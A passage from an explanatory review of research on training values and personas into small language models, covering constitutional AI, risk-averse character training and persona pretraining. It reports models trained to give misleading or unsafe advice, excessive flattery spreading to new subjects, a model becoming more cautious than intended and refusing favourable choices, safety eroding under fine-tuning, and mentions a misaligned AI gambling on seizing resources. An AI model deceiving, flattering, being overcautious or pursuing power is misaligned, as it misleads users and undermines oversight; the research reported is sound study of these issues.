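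A 4B model can therefore keep up a character very well, but this test mostly measures wording, since a classifier can recognise sarcasm whether or not the advice is good. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. The malicious character is an exception. Its constitution favours plausible but misleading advice, and scores on ARC-Challenge, the multiple-choice science test, fell by 17 points for Llama, 10 for Gemma and 6 for Qwen. Tone can't affect those scores, so the models' conduct changed too, although they may simply have learned to give wrong answers from the subtly wrong ones in their training data.

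There is better evidence that a trait can spread to new subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7B to 14B to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, then asked them about others, such as home repairs. An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe. If p is the rate of unsafe answers and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, the results roughly followed

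Φ⁻¹(p on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p on the trained subject)

The slope β measures how strongly the trait carries over. For medicine and home repairs, one line fitted all five models closely (R² = 0.97), so the 7B and 8B models behaved much like the 14B. The fit was looser for some other pairs of subjects. Excessive flattery spread almost completely, appearing at similar rates on new and trained subjects.

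Giving unsafe advice is a matter of conduct rather than style, because politer wording would not make the advice safe. But small models may learn to give bad advice or flatter someone more easily than they learn the habits Sadasivan wanted, because bad advice and flattery take no special ability, while finding a bug in one's own code does.

Refusing a dangerous request is also fairly easy once the model recognises the danger. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its harmful replies, then trains on the new versions. It is trained further using an AI model's comparisons of pairs of replies. Anthropic found that more capable models were better at identifying harm, which is a reason to expect small models to be worse at it.

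Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, nonetheless got a large effect with Llama 3 8B, cutting the success rate of harmful requests from 71% to 42%. This measures behavior, though GPT-4o had chosen the better replies for the second stage of training. The model's conversation score fell by 9.8%, and it sometimes ended its answers by saying goodbye repeatedly. Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emoji in the training data and concluded that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. But Zhang didn't train a larger model on the same data, and cleaning the data might have been enough to stop the repetition.

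Results also vary between models of similar size. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, disabled the refusals of four models of 7B to 9B, then asked them to criticise and rewrite their replies to 90 harmful requests, without any training. The two Llama-based models improved most, while Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B often failed to notice the harm. Llama 3.1 8B often noticed the problem but only added a warning and left the harmful content in, which changed its wording but not its conduct. Disabling refusals had also lowered Qwen's score on one test of moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, so the comparison between families isn't entirely fair.

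### The same training at several sizes

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closer to the comparison that Sadasivan's work lacks. They wanted models to be cautious with their own resources, hoping that a misaligned AI would then accept a modest payment rather than gamble on seizing much more. They wrote 12 versions of a constitution and trained each into four models by on-policy context distillation. In training, the models discussed everyday decisions, such as whether to take a less secure job for a 20% raise. They were then tested on choices between gambles with exact odds, a format not used in training.

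The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended degree of caution.

| Model | Untrained | Trained, average of 12 | Trained, best of 12 | Best constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.3 | 48.7 | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.7 | 77.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.7 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8 | 68.6 | 90.5 | 87.8 |

The only small model, Qwen3.5 9B, gained the least. But the 12B Gemma gained far more than the 27B Qwen, so model family mattered more than size. One possible reason is that the LoRA matrices did not cover many of Qwen's attention layers. All four models could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, so the 9B model's difficulty was learning it permanently.

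Dhoot and colleagues also trained the models on other characters, which helps show whether the models learned the constitution's content. Qwen3.5 9B scored 44.5% after learning to be the keeper of a small mineral museum, almost the same as before training. After learning to enjoy risk, it scored 28.7%. The 9B model's choices therefore moved in the direction each constitution described, though only modestly for the cautious one.

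The score depends on the model's choices, so cautious wording alone can't raise it. But the money was imaginary, and a model can also score well by always choosing the safe option. When accepting a favourable gamble was the right choice, the best Gemma 4 31B student chose correctly 61.5% of the time, down from 82.0% before training, so it had become more cautious than its constitution was meant to make it.

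Developers can also teach values much earlier, during pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents for a 1.7B and a 3B model. Both models became better at following the constitution on which the comments were based and at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful replies. But on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the comments reduced bad choices by about 18 points in the 3B model and only 2 in the 1.7B model.

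This difference may reflect model size or the amount of training data, since the 3B model trained on 500 billion tokens and the 1.7B model on 100 billion. Minder and colleagues scored the dilemmas by the probability the model assigned to each option, so stock phrases could not improve the scores, but the models also didn't have to act on their choices. The tests of harmful requests used written replies, which are closer to actual behavior.

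Further training easily undid that conduct. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the 3B models complied with between 20% and 60% of direct harmful requests, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. A shop that retrains its assistant on new products should probably include some old conversations in which the assistant checked its work.
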